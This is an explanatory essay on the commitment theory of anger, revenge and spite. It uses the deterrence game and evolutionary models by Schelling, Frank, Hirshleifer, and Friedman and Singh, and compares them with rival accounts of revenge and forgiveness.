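# Anger, revenge and spite as evolved commitments to punish

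## Why a costly threat is hard to believe

The commitment theory of the emotions is a proposal in economics and evolutionary psychology about why people take revenge. Punishing someone for a past wrong does not undo it, and the punisher usually loses something by doing it, so a person who weighs only gains and losses has little reason to punish. Anyone who foresees this has little reason to fear that person's threats. According to the theory, anger, vengefulness and perhaps spite evolved because they make such threats credible, meaning that the target expects punishment if she ignores them. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank proposed the theory in the late 1980s, about thirty years after the economist Thomas Schelling worked out the bargaining logic behind it.

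### The deterrence game

A two-player game shows the difficulty. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, call it the deterrence game and use it to study how messages and anger affect punishment. The first mover can share, which ends the game with $7 for her and $13 for the second mover, or she can grab. If she grabs, the second mover can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

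Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last decision and working backwards. After a grab, a second mover who cares only about money accepts, because 3 is better than 0. The first mover can predict this, so she grabs and gets 17 instead of 7. For players who care only about money, grabbing and accepting is the game's one "subgame perfect" equilibrium, the only pair of plans in which each player does the best he or she can at every decision, including those the players never reach.

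Suppose the second mover tells the first mover beforehand that he will punish her if she grabs. This doesn't change the payoffs. Once she has grabbed, he still gets 3 if he lets it go and 0 if he punishes her. She knows this, so she ignores the threat.

If she believed the threat, she would share, and he would have 13 instead of 3 without ever having to punish anyone. She would not need to be certain that he would punish her. Punishment would take away everything she had grabbed, so if she puts the chance of it at q, a grab is worth 17(1 − q) to her on average. That is less than the 7 she gets by sharing once q passes 10/17, or about 59%. The threatened loss is large enough to deter her, but she has no reason to think he would go through with it.

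This reasoning assumes that the players meet once, with nobody watching, and that the second mover cares only about money. Explanations based on reputation drop the first assumption, and the commitment theory drops the second.

### Losing the freedom to back down

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, separated two things that people call threats. Someone who says he will fight if attacked is only reporting what he would want to do anyway. A driver who says he will ram any car that does not give way is threatening something he has no incentive to do, before the event or after it. What the driver does have is an incentive to bind himself, because he gains from the threat and not from the collision, and the more certain the collision looks the less likely it is to happen. Hence Schelling's paradox that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". (The idea came to him in graduate school,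 he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* rather than the book.)

His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Merely saying that $16,000 is his limit will not convince a seller who knows better. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

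The second mover in the deterrence game could do the same. Suppose he signs a contract to pay a bystander $5 if he ever accepts after a grab. Accepting would then lose him $2, while punishing would leave him with $0, so he would punish. The first mover reads the contract and sees that he would get $0 by grabbing and $7 by sharing, so he shares. The second mover gets $13 and owes the bystander nothing. He has gained $10 by making one of his own options worse.

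A contract of this kind is a commitment device, and it works only if the first mover sees it in time and the second mover cannot get out of it. Schelling thought the second condition was harder to meet than it looks. The seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. In the deterrence game, the bystander gets nothing if the second mover punishes, so he should gladly tear up the contract for a dollar. The first mover has $17 at stake and can easily pay him that.

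Schelling described other ways of binding oneself, such as staking one's reputation on the threat or handing the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. He also mentioned feelings, but only in passing. A man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener might pretend to want revenge so badly that his own losses would not stop him, though Schelling thought this easiest for "the truly revengeful". And the buyer's bet gets him the house for $16,000 unless the seller is so enraged that she refuses to sell. This last example deserves more attention than Schelling gave it, because it suggests that a seller with a temper can resist other people's commitments without signing anything herself.

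### Emotions as the binding

Schelling did not ask in that essay where truly revengeful people come from. Hirshleifer (1987) gave an answer in the title of his paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked which tastes would serve a self-interested person best if he could pick them. His opening example, which concerns promises, is a blush that exposes a lie. The blush is embarrassing at the time, but being known to blush can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other. People can solve the problems Frank modelled only by binding themselves to acts that will later look unattractive.

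Frank explained the role of anger in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). As Collins (2012) summarises it in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt discourages people from cheating even when they would gain from it, and anger drives them to punish cheats even when doing so is against their interest. Such feelings matter most for people who give heavy weight to the present, because punishing harms them now and any benefit comes later. One objection is that evolution could have solved the problem more directly, by producing people who see that a short-term loss is worth taking for the sake of reputation. Frank replied that evolution modifies what already exists and does not necessarily produce the best solution. That seems reasonable up to a point, though Collins points out that calculation is sometimes enough without emotion.

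In the deterrence game, the second mover needs only a little anger to make punishing worthwhile. Punishing costs him $3 and destroys $17 of the first mover's money, so he will punish if destroying a dollar of hers is worth more than about 18 cents to him (3/17). If a grab reliably makes him that angry, he is as firmly committed to punishing as he was under the contract, and she has no bystander to buy off.

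In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) compared passion to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a network of bombs that goes off automatically after an attack and that nobody can disarm. In his account, righteous anger deters if the angry person cannot control it and would retaliate however much it harmed him. The film's machine fails to deter because its builders kept it secret. The same problem arises for the theory, because a disposition to punish does not benefit its owner unless others can see it before they act.

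### What has to be true

The theory's explanation of why anger evolved rests on three separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Angry people must carry out their threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the deterrence game, this means giving up $3 after the grab, with no later round in which to earn it back. Pinker's example among nations is Britain's war to recover the Falkland Islands, a colony of little economic or strategic value that Argentina annexed in 1982. Frank reckons that for what the war cost, Britain could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a pension for life. British resolve, however strong it was, had failed to deter the invasion.

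The disposition to punish helps its holder only if other people recognise it and yield to it. The first mover has to judge that this particular second mover is more than 59% likely to punish, the threshold worked out earlier, and then share. A second mover who punishes when nobody expected it ends up with nothing. Experiments in which people pay to retaliate, however many there are, cannot settle whether others recognise the disposition and yield to it.

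The disposition must also benefit its owner on balance. Hirshleifer (1993) argues in *The Affections and the Passions* that emotional players must gain in material payoff to survive competition with self-interested ones, and that feeling better is not enough. In the game, suppose first movers always grab from a man known to accept, who then earns 3 each time, but a fraction r of them share with a man known to punish. The punisher earns 13r on average, which is more than 3 once r exceeds 3/13, or about 23%.

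That test is easy to pass because of the payoffs chosen. If accepting a grab left the second mover with $9 instead of $3, he would need 69% of first movers to yield to his temper just to break even. Real quarrels can also bring retaliation for the retaliation, which the game leaves out, and natural selection depends on surviving descendants, for which dollars are a rough stand-in. One could consistently believe that angry people follow through and that others often give way to them, yet doubt that a hot temper was beneficial overall.

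### Function and motive

Angry people need not be thinking about deterrence. An emotion's evolved function, the effect that led natural selection to favour it, can differ from the person's motive, which is what they want at the time. Pinker makes this distinction for sympathy and gratitude, which he says people feel because those feelings helped their ancestors, not because they hope to gain by them. Reed and DeScioli (2017) make a similar point about disgust in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*. People recoiled from rotten meat long before anyone knew about microbes, and they still recoil from a dead cockroach they know is sterile.

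The theory that revenge evolved to deter requires avengers to have a different motive. A second mover who punished in order to deter would stop as soon as the first mover grabbed, because deterrence would already have failed and only the $3 would still matter to him. To be bound to punish, he has to want her to lose the money for its own sake. The theory therefore predicts that people who have taken revenge will say the other person deserved it. Several rival theories predict this too, so such testimony is weak evidence for any of them. Likewise, a finding that revenge deters people today would not prove that it evolved for that purpose.

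### Anger, vengefulness, spite and calculation

Four different dispositions could make someone punish a grab, and everyday speech runs them together.

Anger is a reaction to a particular event and brings an urge to hit back. Writers disagree about whether it needs someone to blame. In one version of the model in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, a frustrated person can take it out on a blameless bystander, while in other versions another person must be responsible. Anger is a retributive emotion when it is directed at a wrong and moves someone to make the wrongdoer suffer a loss.

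Dufwenberg and his co-authors work with frustration, which they define as the shortfall between what a player expected and the best he can now get. The second mover's utility after a grab is then

his money − θ × his frustration × her money,

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her. If he expected her to share, he expected 13, can now get at most 3, and has a frustration of 10. Accepting is worth 3 − 170θ to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, roughly 0.018. If he expected the grab all along, his frustration is zero and he accepts, however large his θ. Anger of this kind protects only people who have come to expect decent treatment. Someone used to exploitation would, on this model, go on putting up with it.

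Vengefulness is the desire to harm someone who has wronged you, as an end in itself. It can outlast both the surprise and the anger. A vengeful second mover would still punish a grab they had expected.

Spite is a willingness to pay to make another person worse off whether or not they did anything wrong. Schelling wrote that his thwarted seller might hold back the house "in sheer spite", but she has a grievance, so anger or vengefulness is the closer word. Hirshleifer draws a related distinction between "affections", which are lasting goodwill or ill will towards particular people, and "passions", which respond to what someone has just done. The deterrence game is a poor way to tell spite from anger. A spiteful man who would pay up to 20 cents to destroy each dollar of the first mover's payoff punishes every grab, as an angry man would. Even if the rules also let him wipe out both payoffs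 after she had shared, he would leave them alone, because he would be giving up 13 to destroy 7, or about $1.86 for each dollar. Mild spite can therefore look like a concern for justice when the payoffs from fair treatment are expensive to destroy.

Calculated punishment needs no emotion. The punisher takes a loss now because he expects a larger return later, like the bargainer in Schelling's essay who stands firm today so that people will believe his next threat. He doesn't punish when he expects no later return, so in a single, anonymous deterrence game he accepts the $3.

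Experimenters mostly use a few other games to tell these motives apart. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The deterrence game is close to a simplified ultimatum game with only two possible offers, where the generous one is accepted automatically.

The impunity game is an ultimatum game in which a player who rejects an offer loses his own share but the proposer keeps hers. In the private version, the proposer never learns of the rejection, so she can't be hurt by it or learn from it.

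In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a fund that benefits all of them, and each gains by letting the others pay. Experimenters often let members punish one another too. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) did this in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, using a variant where every payment into the fund left the group poorer.

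## Models in which a taste for revenge is selected

Whether a hot temper benefits a person depends on how others respond to it, and their response depends on how common hot-tempered people are and how easily they can be recognized. These factors all affect one another, so the question is hard to settle by verbal argument alone. Most of the models that address it use the "indirect evolutionary approach", which the economists Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992.

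### From preferences to payoffs

In a simple evolutionary model, selection acts on behaviour, so punishing spreads if creatures that punish do better than those that don't. In the indirect approach, selection acts on preferences. Each person starts with a preference, which may come from genes or upbringing, and does what he likes best given what he can tell about the person he faces. The two players' choices determine their material payoffs, such as food or money, and the preferences of those with higher payoffs become more common in the next generation.

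In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) let the pleasure of revenge affect a person's choices but do not count it in his material payoff. They thus judge a taste for revenge by its material consequences, as Hirshleifer did. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the same test to people who retaliate when it is too late to prevent the harm, and argued that mutants with an incentive to do so can have greater reproductive success.

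Suppose the second movers in the deterrence game are either mild or vengeful. If the first mover grabs, a mild man takes his $3, while a vengeful man destroys both payoffs. First movers care only about money. They recognise a vengeful man with probability d and never mistake a mild man for a vengeful one. A first mover who recognises a vengeful man shares, because grabbing would get her nothing. Otherwise she grabs, at least while vengeful men are rare.

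If first movers recognise a fraction d of vengeful men, a vengeful man averages 13d dollars and a mild man gets $3. The break-even value of d is therefore 23%, the same as the break-even fraction of first movers who yield, found earlier. If first movers recognise half of vengeful men, a vengeful man averages $6.50, more than twice what the mild man gets. If they recognise only a tenth, he averages $1.30 and his type dies out.

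So a single vengeful mutant can prosper in a mild population, provided that first movers would recognise him about one time in four. He can go unnoticed most of the time, but the requirement is still demanding, because first movers who have only met mild men have no reason to watch for signs of a temper or to know what they mean. The chance of recognition, d, could therefore be much lower for the first vengeful man than for the thousandth.

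### When vengeful men are common

If first movers can't tell vengeful men from mild ones at all, the chance that a man will punish a grab is the proportion of vengeful men. First movers therefore grab from everyone while that proportion is below 10/17, or about 59%, the level at which a threat begins to deter. Below that level, a vengeful man always gets nothing and a mild man always gets $3, so rare vengeful mutants can't spread.

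When more than 59% of men are vengeful, first movers share with everyone and both types earn $13. Vengefulness then gives a man no advantage, because a mild man gets the same protection from other men's tempers. *Negative Reciprocity* (Friedman and Singh, 2003) treats this free-riding as a problem intrinsic to revenge. Any small cost of vengefulness puts the vengeful at a disadvantage. If first movers sometimes grab by mistake, for example, a vengeful man loses the $3 that a mild man would keep. The vengeful slowly become fewer until they fall below 59%, at which point first movers start grabbing and the vengeful disappear.

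The outcome changes when only some vengeful men show their tempers, because a first mover must then allow for the chance that a man who looks mild is vengeful. She shares even with a man who looks mild if the vengeful make up more than 10/(17 − 7d) of the population, which is about 74% when d is one half. Above that level, free-riders become more common, as before. Below it, first movers go back to grabbing from men who look mild. This hurts mild men every time but vengeful men only when their tempers don't show, so the vengeful become more common again.

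The population can settle at the boundary, where first movers grab from men who look mild just often enough that mild and vengeful men do equally well. If d is one half and one in twenty intended shares accidentally becomes a grab, this happens when first movers deliberately grab from only about 4.5% of the men who look mild. Most mild men at this point benefit from the deterrence that vengeful men provide, and selection does not remove them.

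### General results on observability

Several theorists have asked how far results like these depend on the particular game. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) reviews this work. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed that when people can observe each other's preferences, some departure from pure self-interest gives its owner an advantage of the kind Schelling and Frank described in almost every game. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that if people observe each other's preferences perfectly, or with high enough probability, the only stable outcomes are efficient ones, meaning those that give the players the largest possible total payoff.

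In the deterrence game, sharing and grabbing both give the players a combined $20, and only punishment reduces the total. Efficiency is therefore a reason not to carry out the threat, but it doesn't determine who gets the larger share, so this second result doesn't imply that victims do better.

A preference usually has to be visible to others before it can spread, but there are exceptions. Heller and Mohlin mention a 2013 model by Gamba in which preferences other than self-interest evolve although nobody can observe them. Gamba drops the usual requirement that players hold correct beliefs about situations they never reach. This might help an avenger, because a first mover who has always shared has never found out what happens to people who grab. But the first mover has to fear punishment to begin with, and if she ever grabs by accident, she may learn that there was nothing to fear.

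### How strong the taste becomes

The models above include only two types, so they cannot show how vengeful people should become. Slightly milder avengers might keep outdoing fiercer ones until no vengefulness was left. In their 2009 model, Friedman and Singh allow every degree of vengefulness and assume that nobody sees it perfectly.

In one model, a man can keep to himself, which gives him and his partner 0 each, or he can trust her. If she cooperates, each gets 1. If she cheats, she gets 2 and he loses 1. He can then harm her, losing c himself for each unit of harm. A man whose vengefulness is v gets satisfaction worth v ln h from causing harm h, so he chooses h to maximize v ln h − ch, which gives h = v/c. Revenge therefore lowers his payoff by v and hers by v/c. Cheating gains her only 1 over cooperating, so if she knows how vengeful he is, she cooperates whenever v is greater than c.

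Friedman and Singh add two sources of error. People sometimes do the opposite of what they intended (someone who meant to keep a promise oversleeps), and partners sometimes misjudge a man's temper. In their numerical example, harm costs half a unit per unit inflicted, a vengeful man spends 2 on revenge, people slip 5% of the time and partners misjudge him 10% of the time. Average payoffs then depend on how many men are vengeful:

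| Vengeful share of the population | What people try to do | Vengeful men earn | Mild men earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 3.6% | Nobody trusts; partners cheat if trusted | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Only vengeful men trust; partners cooperate with men who look vengeful | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| Above 75% | Everyone trusts; partners always cooperate | 0.760 | 0.855 |

The first two ranges overlap because either pattern can sustain itself there. Vengeful men also do better when their share is between 13.6% and 75%. Their share therefore drifts towards 75% from either side, much as in the deterrence game.

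In the long run the strength of the taste changes as well, and two effects pull against each other. A fiercer man is easier to recognise, so fewer partners cheat him. But he also spends more each time one does. Friedman and Singh assume that a partner misjudges him with probability ½ exp(−kv²), where a higher k means sharper perception. A man with no temper is then a coin toss, and an extremely vengeful one is unmistakable. The level at which the two effects balance, with vengeful and mild men earning the same, satisfies

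kv³ + 2kv² + 2 = 2 exp(kv²).

The value of v is about 1.4 when k = 0.5 and about 4.5 when k = 0.1. The man loses only 1 when he is cheated, so in both cases he gives up more for revenge than he lost. In the numerical example, a v just above 0.5 would deter partners who could read him perfectly. The rest of his temper serves to make it visible to them. The equation includes neither what he gives up to punish nor the rate of slips.

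The model thus implies that people should take the harshest revenge where others are worst at reading them. As perception sharpens, avengers become so much milder that partners misjudge them more often, about 19% of the time at k = 0.5 compared with 7% at k = 0.1. Testing this would require an independent measure of how well people in different societies can read each other.

I would not put much weight on the exact figures, since they depend on an assumed formula for perception. The overall pattern holds for many other formulas, but not all. If the chance of misjudging a man falls too slowly as his temper rises (roughly in proportion to 1/v), extra ferocity does too little to help others recognize his temper, and the vengeful equilibrium does not exist. Friedman and Singh leave open whether a population would stay at their equilibrium after a disturbance, although in their simulations populations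 that start nearby seem to average out to it.

A more serious difficulty is that a second equilibrium, with no vengeful men and no trust, exists whatever the costs and error rates. To leave it, a population has to get past the range where v is below c, in which revenge leaves a man worse off and still deters nobody. Friedman and Singh (2004) call this the threshold problem in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, and look for a solution in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly.

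Suppose a partner gives the next dealing a weight δ between 0 and 1 relative to this one, and expects cooperation to continue only if she cooperates now. If the man she deals with is not vengeful, she cooperates when δ is above ½. If he is, she cooperates when δ is above (c − v)/(2c − v), where v is the strength of his vengefulness and c is the strength needed to deter a stranger. When v is half of c, the threshold is one third. A weak taste for revenge can therefore be useful inside the group, and once it is strong enough it can deter outsiders too. This route seems plausible, but it makes the commitment theory less of an alternative to reputation than it first appeared, because the disposition that later deters strangers starts among people who will meet again.

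### Fakers

So far, no mild man in the deterrence game has passed for a vengeful one. Suppose that some learn to look fierce, and that first movers believe them with the same probability, d, as they recognise real avengers. A faker gets $13 when the first mover believes him and $3 when she doesn't. If d is one half, he averages $8, while a real avenger averages $6.50 and an openly mild man gets $3. The faker does better than the real avenger because he deters first movers just as often but never has to take revenge.

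A few fakers do no damage. A first mover who meets a fierce-looking man still shares if at least 10/17 of such men are genuine, so up to 41% of them can be bluffing. But the fakers keep earning more than the men they imitate, so their share grows past 41%. She then starts to grab from fierce-looking men, and the avengers lose everything while the fakers still get $3. If faking is free, the fierce look therefore stops working as a signal, and the avengers then die out.

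Friedman and Singh compare this to mimicry in butterflies. Monarchs feed on toxic milkweed, which makes them unpalatable, and birds learn to avoid their bright markings. Viceroys have evolved nearly the same markings and, in this account, are protected without eating milkweed. Once Viceroys are common, it becomes worthwhile for hungry birds to taste the butterflies and spit out the unpalatable ones. If Monarchs survive being tasted, both kinds can persist. Otherwise, the Monarchs may have to migrate ahead of their imitators, or the Viceroys may become unpalatable themselves. Friedman and Singh consider the field evidence on these possibilities inconclusive.

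The human counterpart of tasting is to provoke someone and see what happens. A genuine avenger who is tested this way in the deterrence game ends up with $0, and with a reputation if anyone is watching, but one who is tested in a knife fight might die.

A signal can also survive if it costs a bluffer more than it costs an avenger. In the deterrence game, suppose that looking fierce costs a mild man f and an angry man nothing. The bluffer now averages 3 + 10d − f, which is less than the avenger's 13d if f is greater than 3(1 − d). With d at one half, any cost above $1.50 is enough. Bluffing would still beat open mildness until the cost reached $5, but avengers would do better than bluffers, so selection could maintain them. This is a weaker requirement than that nobody can fake anger, though I don't know how one would put a dollar value on the difficulty of faking it.

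Friedman and Singh suggest a few things that could deter people from faking the marks of an avenger. People who aren't tough may find tattooing too painful. Avengers may also acquire new marks as imitators copy the old ones, so that no equilibrium is reached. And groups may punish outsiders who copy them, as when higher castes in Indian villages enforced codes of dress. Friedman and Singh prefer a solution in which members who fall short of their group's expected level of vengefulness towards outsiders lose status, and with it access to things like land and marriage partners. This makes the explanation depend partly on selection among groups, and less on individual advantage.

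Heller and Mohlin take a more general approach and let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each person in their model has a preference and a level of cunning, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two people of different levels meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences perfectly and can make him believe anything about what she will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and neither is deceived.

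They show that in almost all games only efficient behaviour can be stable. For games in which a player can hold an opponent below the efficient payoff, they also work out when efficient behaviour is stable. Suppose extra cunning lowers a player's payoff by k and fools a naive opponent with probability p. Using it to gain g is worthwhile on average if pg is greater than k, so efficient behaviour survives only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than k/p. If several levels of cunning are available, the gain must be smaller than the lowest k/p. For example, if k is 1 and p is one half, the threshold is 2, so efficient behaviour can survive when the gain from departing from it is 1.5 but not when it is 3.

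An openly mild player in the deterrence game faces the same calculation when he decides whether to bluff. He gains $10 whenever she believes him, so bluffing pays if f/d is less than 10. Heller and Mohlin's theorems concern symmetric games in which both players choose at once, so they apply to threats only by analogy. The theorems also assume that cunning always carries a penalty and that equally cunning people see through each other, and I think the results depend heavily on these assumptions. Robson and Samuelson, whom they quote, had complained in 2011 that theorists took it for granted that people's faces reveal what they feel, even though the face, the feeling and the observer's reaction all evolved. Heller and Mohlin partly answer the complaint, but why deception should carry a penalty remains unexplained.

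Signalling a readiness to punish also works only if others respond to the signal. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. Its punishers give up some of their payoff to advertise each punishment after carrying it out. The model also includes ordinary cheats and fearful cheats, who cooperate with anyone known to have punished. With the payoffs in the main illustration, a punisher gets 1 from a fearful cheat but loses 3 against an ordinary one, after the losses from punishing and advertising. Against a known punisher, a fearful cheat gets 1 and an ordinary cheat loses 1. Punishers and fearful cheats therefore each do better when the other is present, and Cimpeanu and Han doubt that either would prevail alone. This helps with the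 puzzle of how revenge could get started when nobody has yet learned to fear the first vengeful person. But no one in the model can advertise a punishment that never took place, so it doesn't show how the signal could survive bluffing.

### Turning down money

The much larger literature on how cooperation evolves offers an alternative to the commitment models. Most of it concerns the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In these models, cooperation spreads because people interact mainly with relatives or neighbours, meet repeatedly, or choose their partners. In models built on relatedness, people evolve a willingness to give something up for another person's benefit.

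A responder in the ultimatum game who turns down $2 out of $10 loses $2 and costs the proposer $8. He makes the proposer worse off, so it is wrong to call him cooperative, as people sometimes do when they put all departures from selfishness under one heading.

The cooperation models are hard to extend to someone who takes revenge. He might dislike inequality, as people do in a well-known 1999 model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, and carry that dislike from one game to another, but selection through relatedness does not produce such a taste. Under Hamilton's rule, a person should help another when the other's gain in fitness, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds his own loss. This fixes the rate at which he should trade his own fitness for the other person's, so it does not make him generous to someone while he is ahead and destructive towards the same person when he falls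 behind. People are not simply spiteful either, since in other games they voluntarily return money to strangers who have trusted them.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found in 2003 that responders rejected an unequal split less often when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. A preference for equal outcomes doesn't explain this either, because it doesn't depend on what else the proposer could have offered. The finding makes sense if the purpose of the disposition is to influence proposers, because a threat can't get a better offer from someone who has none to make.

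The other standard explanations fare no better, at least on their own:

- If people take turns as proposer, keeping everything every other day gives each of them about as much as splitting evenly every day. Repetition therefore creates little pressure to reject.
- Choice of partner works against the responder. A proposer who can choose would rather deal with someone who accepts anything.
- Rejections might enforce a norm that helps the group, by moving money to people who need it more. But in 1996 Kagel, Kim and Moser had people divide chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. A norm of that kind should have sent more chips to whoever valued them more, and the opposite happened.

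Commitment explains the rejection directly. The responder loses by rejecting, but being known as someone who would reject raises the offers he gets. Because the responder himself benefits, the explanation doesn't depend on benefits to relatives or a group.

This is an appealing account of the evidence, but it has two gaps. First, in the simplest version, proposers can see exactly what a responder would accept and offer no more than that, so selection favours responders who demand more and more, until they take nearly the whole sum. People in experiments don't behave like that, so something must hold their demands down, perhaps that others can't see exactly what they would accept. Second, the argument relies largely on ruling out alternatives. The reasoning is that because people reject low offers, commitment must have evolved to be visible in some way, but that is the claim most in doubt.

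This mechanism does not favour fairness. Suppose the first mover in the deterrence game is a shopkeeper with $20 in the till and the second mover is a racketeer. If she "shares", she pays him $13 in protection money. If she "grabs", she pays him only $3, and he can accept that or burn down the shop and leave both with nothing. Because the payoffs are the same as before, a violent temper spreads among racketeers if shopkeepers recognise it more than 23% of the time, the same threshold as for righteous anger among people who have been cheated.

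In Friedman and Singh's trust game, both players gain from the avenger's temper, whereas in the ultimatum game the responder gains at the proposer's expense. Extortion can be worse than either, because extortionists sometimes carry out the threatened damage and often take money from people poorer than themselves. If commitment explains why people stand up for themselves, it should also explain some of the threats they face.

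### Does the game theory make sense?

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object that Frank's version of the theory rests on an incoherent model. Frank claims that emotions make people carry out threats and keep promises reliably enough to support cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas. Ross and Dumouchel argue that this commits him to constrained maximisation, the philosopher David Gauthier's proposal that a rational person can adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it. They accept the game theorist Ken Binmore's criticism that games that allow this make no consistent mathematical sense.

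The difficulty is that an emotion cannot change what a rational player does without also changing the game. If the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma represent everything a player cares about, he prefers to cheat whatever the other player does, so if he cooperates he is doing what he likes less. If guilt makes him prefer to cooperate, the original payoffs left something out, and he was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

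The models in this section seem to me to avoid this problem because they use two sets of payoffs. Money or fitness determines which preferences spread, and the players' own preferences determine what they do. After a grab, a vengeful man prefers to destroy both payoffs, so he maximises in the ordinary way and no one has to constrain him. Friedman and Singh's avenger likewise picks the amount of harm he likes best, which is irrational only in the sense that it lowers his fitness. His partner can work backwards from this choice as she would with any other player, and her predicted cooperation is a standard equilibrium of the game in which payoffs reflect the players' own preferences.

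Frank asked in his 1987 paper what tastes a self-interested person would choose to have, and the paper can also be read this way. Ross and Dumouchel base their reading partly on later revisions to his theory, and the objection may be fair to those. The objection has less force against threats than against promises to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Battigalli and colleagues, whose frustration model of anger appeared in the previous section, also make anger part of what the player wants.

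Ross and Dumouchel think Frank identified something real but got the psychology wrong by treating emotions as inner states of individuals. In their view, emotions are social signals whose meanings are fixed by culturally evolved conventions, and they help people settle which game they are playing. On this account, emotions can act as commitments in assurance games, where each player will cooperate if confident that the other will, but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

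This matters for the models above whether or not anger exists outside the angry person. They reduce recognition to a single number, d or k, as if it were a property of the avenger or of human eyesight. If people have to learn what a raised voice or a long silence means, the number will differ from place to place. A man who is feared at home might then be repeatedly robbed abroad, even though his temper is the same.

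## Other explanations of how revenge evolved

In the commitment models, a vengeful man benefits because people who might take something from him can tell beforehand that he would retaliate, so they don't take it. If nobody can tell that he is vengeful, he gains nothing from it until he has taken revenge. The main rival theories explain revenge by benefits that come after it, or that go to someone other than the avenger.

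### Teaching a lesson

In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak propose that people have a psychological system for revenge that evolved because retaliation deters later harm. Suppose the players in the deterrence game meet twice. A second mover who accepts both grabs ends up with $6. If he punishes the first grab and the first mover learns not to grab again, he gets nothing at the first meeting and $13 at the second. Onlookers may also learn not to grab from him.

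To learn it, she has to connect her loss with what she did, and conclude that he would do the same again. McCullough and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, since a person could be vengeful only now and then. The disposition therefore still has to be made visible, but through past conduct instead of an angry face. They cite an analysis by the sociologist Linda Molm of five laboratory studies, in which pairs of people had 250 consecutive chances to reward each other, punish each other or withhold a reward. Pairs who punished in response to bad treatment rewarded each other more often, while pairs who punished regardless of how they were treated rewarded each other less often. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that punishment teaches something.

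Revenge in a single anonymous game cannot teach anyone not to harm the avenger in future. McCullough and colleagues say that people take revenge there anyway because revenge evolved among people who usually met again. Their example is a driver who retaliates against a stranger. They expect harm to provoke anger, and anger to provoke retaliation, whether or not retaliating benefits the avenger. This is reasonable as biology, but it means that punishment in one-shot games is not evidence against the theory, although the games seem designed to test it.

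### Bargaining for better treatment

In 2009 the psychologists Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides gave a related account, in which anger functions to make other people place more value on the angry person's welfare. Researchers in this school call that value a "welfare tradeoff ratio". If a woman's ratio toward a man is 1:1, she will make him lose a dollar only if she gains at least a dollar herself. At 1:2, she will make him lose up to $2 for each dollar she gains.

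A grab in the deterrence game moves $10 from him to her. He learns that she values his dollar no more than her own, which should anger him only if he expected her to value it more. The same grab should therefore anger him more if it comes from a friend. An accident should not anger him, because he learns nothing from it about how she values him. The account has more trouble explaining anger between strangers in a laboratory, who have little reason to expect such high regard from each other.

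McCullough and colleagues report that stronger men are more prone to anger, have had more success in conflicts and think more highly of aggression. Among women, attractiveness, not strength, predicts these things, perhaps because attractive women find it easier to recruit male allies. This fits the idea that anger is useful to people who have bargaining power, but stronger men might also learn that anger works because they usually win.

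In a commentary on McCullough and colleagues, the psychologist Vladimir Konečni points to neglected experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which people could give what they thought were electric shocks to someone who had insulted them. They retaliated less if they had already seen someone else hurt the insulter. Konečni thinks such findings are compatible with an evolutionary account of revenge, but this one seems hard to explain as bargaining or deterrence, because being hurt by someone else gives the insulter no reason to treat the person he insulted better.

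### When to forgive

If two people each copy whatever the other did last, a single act of cheating can set off a long run of retaliation, which either could stop by letting one offence pass. An avenger may also lose a friend whose help was worth more than any deterrence the revenge provides.

McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, which holds revenge back and signals goodwill when a relationship is worth saving. It relies on estimates of how likely the wrongdoer is to do harm again and how valuable she is likely to be in future. In one study they followed people for 100 days after someone had harmed them. Those who saw more value in the relationship forgave faster, even after allowing for how painful the offence was and whether the offender had apologised. Other studies have found that admitting guilt without showing remorse or offering compensation can make forgiveness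 less likely. This makes sense if victims are trying to predict how the offender will behave, because the admission confirms that the harm was deliberate.

McCullough and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of regard that revenge and forgiveness may raise. "Monitored" regard depends on whether the person might find out how he is treated and respond, as when people treat a colleague they fear with great care at work but run him down in private. "Intrinsic" regard persists without monitoring. In their account, revenge raises only monitored regard, so it gives no protection against harm done in secret, while forgiveness is an attempt to raise intrinsic regard.

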